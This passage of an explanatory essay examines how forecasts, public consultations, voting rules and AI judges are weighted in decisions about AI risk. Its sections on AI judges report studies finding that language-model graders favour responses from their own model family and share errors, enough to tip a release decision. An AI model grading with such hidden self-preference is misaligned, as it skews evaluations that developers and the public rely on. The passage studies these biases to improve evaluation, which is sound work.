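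The specialists may have seen dangers that the superforecasters missed. People who already fear a disaster may also be more likely to make a career of studying it, which would be selection bias of the kind that Ingham and Wiens describe. Pew asked different experts a different question, so the two results do not conflict. But an assigner can get a reassuring panel by inviting conference speakers, or a worried one by inviting specialists in catastrophic risk, and truthfully say in either case that they consulted experts.

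Forecasting records so far offer little help in choosing whose views on long-term risk should count for more. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares people's accuracy on them with their forecasts of long-term risk. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others.

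As with the votes in Manfredi's theorem, weighting people by track record changes a group's average forecast only if the weights are correlated with their forecasts. If accuracy is unrelated to predicted risk, that correlation is about zero in a large group, so the weights barely change the average.

In a small group, whoever sets the weights can change the forecast by accident. Suppose five people put the risk of a disaster at 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%, an average of 5.8%. If the person with the best short-term record gets half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the forecast is 11% if that person's estimate was 20%, and 4% if it was 1%. A developer would find it easy to believe that the 4% forecast was more scientific.

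The missing correlation shows only that the best short-term forecasters have no shared view of the long-term questions for a group to adopt. It does not prove that short-term skill is useless for long-term forecasts, because that would require knowing how the long-term questions turn out.

The tournament also shows that the choice of seed questions can affect which group is favoured. Forecasters underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across these four questions, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. A score based only on these questions would favour the specialists, and therefore their more pessimistic view of AI, while a score based on all 38 questions would treat the two groups about equally.

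The strength of the evidence for the specialists depends on how related the four questions are. Multiplying the probabilities as if the questions were independent makes the results about 65 times as likely under the specialists' forecasts. But all four depended largely on how fast AI would improve, and if they amount to a single question, the ratio is only about 2.5. It seems reasonable to give the specialists somewhat more weight on the pace of AI progress. The results are only weak evidence about whether fast progress leads to disaster.

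Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. When forecasts of a risk can't be checked for decades, taking the median from a varied group is probably safer than giving a few forecasters most of the weight.

### How public consultations count people

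Organisers who ask the public about AI seldom give anyone extra votes for competence. More often, they influence the result by deciding who takes part, which proposals people see and what happens to the answers.

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. People outside the United States had no vote. The organisers removed some proposals, such as duplicates and ones they considered irrelevant, and rewrote the popular ones in a form suitable for training. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting "public constitution".

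The voting software, Polis, also introduced weights that were easy to overlook. It sorted participants into groups that tended to vote alike, then scored each proposal by roughly multiplying the shares of each group that agreed with it. Suppose one group has 700 members and the other has 300. A proposal supported by 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one has 72% support overall, but scores only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A proposal supported by 65% of each group scores 0.42 and ranks higher, even though its overall support is lower. For this proposal, one vote from the smaller group affects the score about 2.3 times as much as one from the larger. These weights protect minorities and are not based on competence. They also depend on how the software divides people into groups.

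In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries how its models should behave, and compared their answers with its own written rules. Where people disagreed with the rules, OpenAI decided after seeing their answers which rules to change, and it changed some and kept others.

Opinion polls use weights openly. If young adults make up 20% of the population but only 10% of a sample, each young person's answer counts double. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 American adults, weighted its sample by sex, age, race, education and vote at the previous presidential election. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI development completely. They preferred to slow it down, and tended not to trust companies alone to manage it responsibly. This is useful evidence of what the public wants, but it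 doesn't provide a risk limit for a particular model, because "slow down" could mean accepting a 1% risk or a 0.001% risk.

Saeri and colleagues used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers over several rounds. Sharing reasons helps correct misunderstandings but makes the final answers less independent. The study did not weight answers by the experts' forecasting records. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic result within five years if nobody took further precautions. Five risks stayed above 10% even with practical precautions. The researchers describe these figures as a summary of beliefs, not as tested frequencies.

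The experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to these risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard in this, since the people who could reduce the risk are not the most exposed to it. This is also a reason to use such a panel to estimate how likely harm is, and to ask the exposed people separately how much of it they would accept.

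### Voting theory for AI and its limits

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, and his colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their preferences, when people disagree about how a model should behave. One of their proposals uses a voting rule to combine people's rankings of a model's responses before training. In another, the developer predicts how each person would judge a new response and combines the predicted votes, which lets the developer correct for groups missing from its sample. Both proposals make the weights explicit, so outsiders can dispute them.

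The theory also shows how to change a result without changing anyone's weight. Conitzer and his colleagues discuss independence of clones, the property that adding a near-copy of an option should not affect whether that option or its copies win. Suppose 60 people prefer to delay a model and 40 prefer to release it. The developer adds a third option, "release with a press statement", which everyone ranks just below plain release. If a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none, delay gets 120 points and release gets 140. The developer has reversed a 60–40 defeat by adding an option, even though all 100 people still have equal votes.

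In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) objects to combining preferences at all. She draws on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. She admits that the theorem does not strictly apply to how developers train models, but she infers from it that no method of combination is neutral. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a developer can give each user the style they prefer instead of imposing the majority's.

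That works well for tone, but a developer can't confine a model's risks to the people who accept them. A cyberattack can hit a hospital whose patients have never used a chatbot. Gârbacea would keep safety limits that apply to everyone, so someone would still have to decide whose opinions set those limits.

### AI judges that favour related models

Developers often use a language model to grade other models' responses, because having people check every response would be too slow and expensive. The AI judge can favour text that resembles its own, even though it has no salary or career to protect.

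It is hard to measure whether an AI judge favours its own model family, meaning models from the same developer's series, because the judge may be picking that family's responses for their quality. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separates favouritism from quality by holding the responses fixed and changing the judge. It used four families of openly available models, and no judge graded its own responses. The Qwen judge gave Qwen responses 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. For the weaker Yi family, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%, so the gap was 7.6 points in both cases. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have made the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge almost fair, because the weakness of Yi's responses hid its judge's favouritism.

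All four AI judges favoured responses from their own model family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Adjusting for human opinions of the same responses did not reduce the effect. Much of it may come from familiarity, since the judges tended to support text that was easy for them to predict. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, but that does not prove familiarity was the cause.

A bias of this size could decide whether a model is released. Suppose a developer requires its new model to match or beat a rival's in at least half of the comparisons, and impartial judges would prefer it in 47%. Judges from its own family, with the average bias of 6.7 points, would prefer it in about 54%. A panel with half its judges from that family would prefer it in just over 50%, so the model would pass. This assumes that judges are as biased about safety as they were about general quality, which the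 experiment did not test. Awuni and colleagues did find that replacing a panel balanced between families with one of a different make-up altered 18.5% of the results.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every AI judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding who wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no self-preference in a blind test. Its ten models judged sets of rules for a story, selected from a shared list, so the selections carried no trace of anyone's writing style. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it.

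The two studies are probably compatible. If judges respond to familiar style, hiding names without changing the text leaves most of the bias in place, but removing the style eliminates it. Developers should still hide names, since labels can cause their own bias, but they also need judges from other model families.

### Errors that AI judges share

Adding judges from other companies does not make the panel's votes independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. He counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. He then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

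*n* = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6.

On the first set of questions, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even the panel's unanimous verdicts on this set were wrong about one time in 11, which would almost never have happened if the judges had been independent. On two other sets, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member.

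Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped. Even with access to the correct answers, that method and Dawid and Skene's closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. One reason is that the judges had similar accuracy, from 64% to 72% on the first set. With only two options, their log-odds weights would range from about 0.6 to 0.9, so a weighted vote would nearly always agree with an equal one. More importantly, weights can only select from the answers the judges gave. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, so no set of positive weights could have produced the right answer on those.

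Kohli's standard of correctness is open to question, because people often disagreed about these sentences and the majority may sometimes have been wrong. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar result with ten other judges, which were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Model family and style of instructions alone did not explain the shared errors. Two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore reduces shared error somewhat, but much of it remains.

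Shared mistakes matter most when a developer counts people and AI judges together. If nine AI judges and three people each have one vote, the models will outvote all three people whenever they make the same mistake. Counting the nine as two or three votes would better reflect the evidence they provide. If one AI judge is clearly the best, using it alone and having people check a sample of its verdicts may work better than a panel. But the developer would need human answers to identify that judge, and so would still have to decide which people's answers to trust.

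### What equal weights can and cannot settle

Equal weights make most sense when deciding how much risk is acceptable, because an AI engineer has no better claim than a bus driver to say how much danger the bus driver should live with. They also prevent the developer from giving more weight to people who share its tolerance for risk. The developer would struggle to find someone everyone trusts to set the weights instead, since 62% of the public and 53% of the experts in a Pew Research Center survey had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

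Equal weights can waste knowledge on technical facts. In the forecasting tournament, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile of the participants. In the earlier example, the three specialists forecast 2% and the nine others forecast 6%, so the equally weighted average is 5%. If the specialists are right, equal weighting would lead the group to reject a model that met the public's own limit of 3%.

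Equal voting also requires a decision about who gets a vote. About half of American adults did not use AI chatbots in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center, so a developer that consulted only its users would give that half no weight. A survey of American adults gives no weight to people abroad, even if the model is available worldwide. Organisers have to exclude some people, who then have less say than someone with the smallest vote in Mill's scheme. A developer can therefore treat all its participants equally and still favour itself by inviting the people who have most to gain.

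Even when everyone has a vote, some people have more at stake than others. If a release would save 900 people a few minutes a day and put 100 others at risk of losing their jobs, an equal vote could approve it by 900 to 100. Giving more votes to those at risk would protect them better, but somebody would have to measure each person's risk, and people would have a reason to exaggerate theirs. Letting the group at risk veto the release or negotiate compensation would avoid comparing individuals, but someone would still have to decide who belongs to the group.
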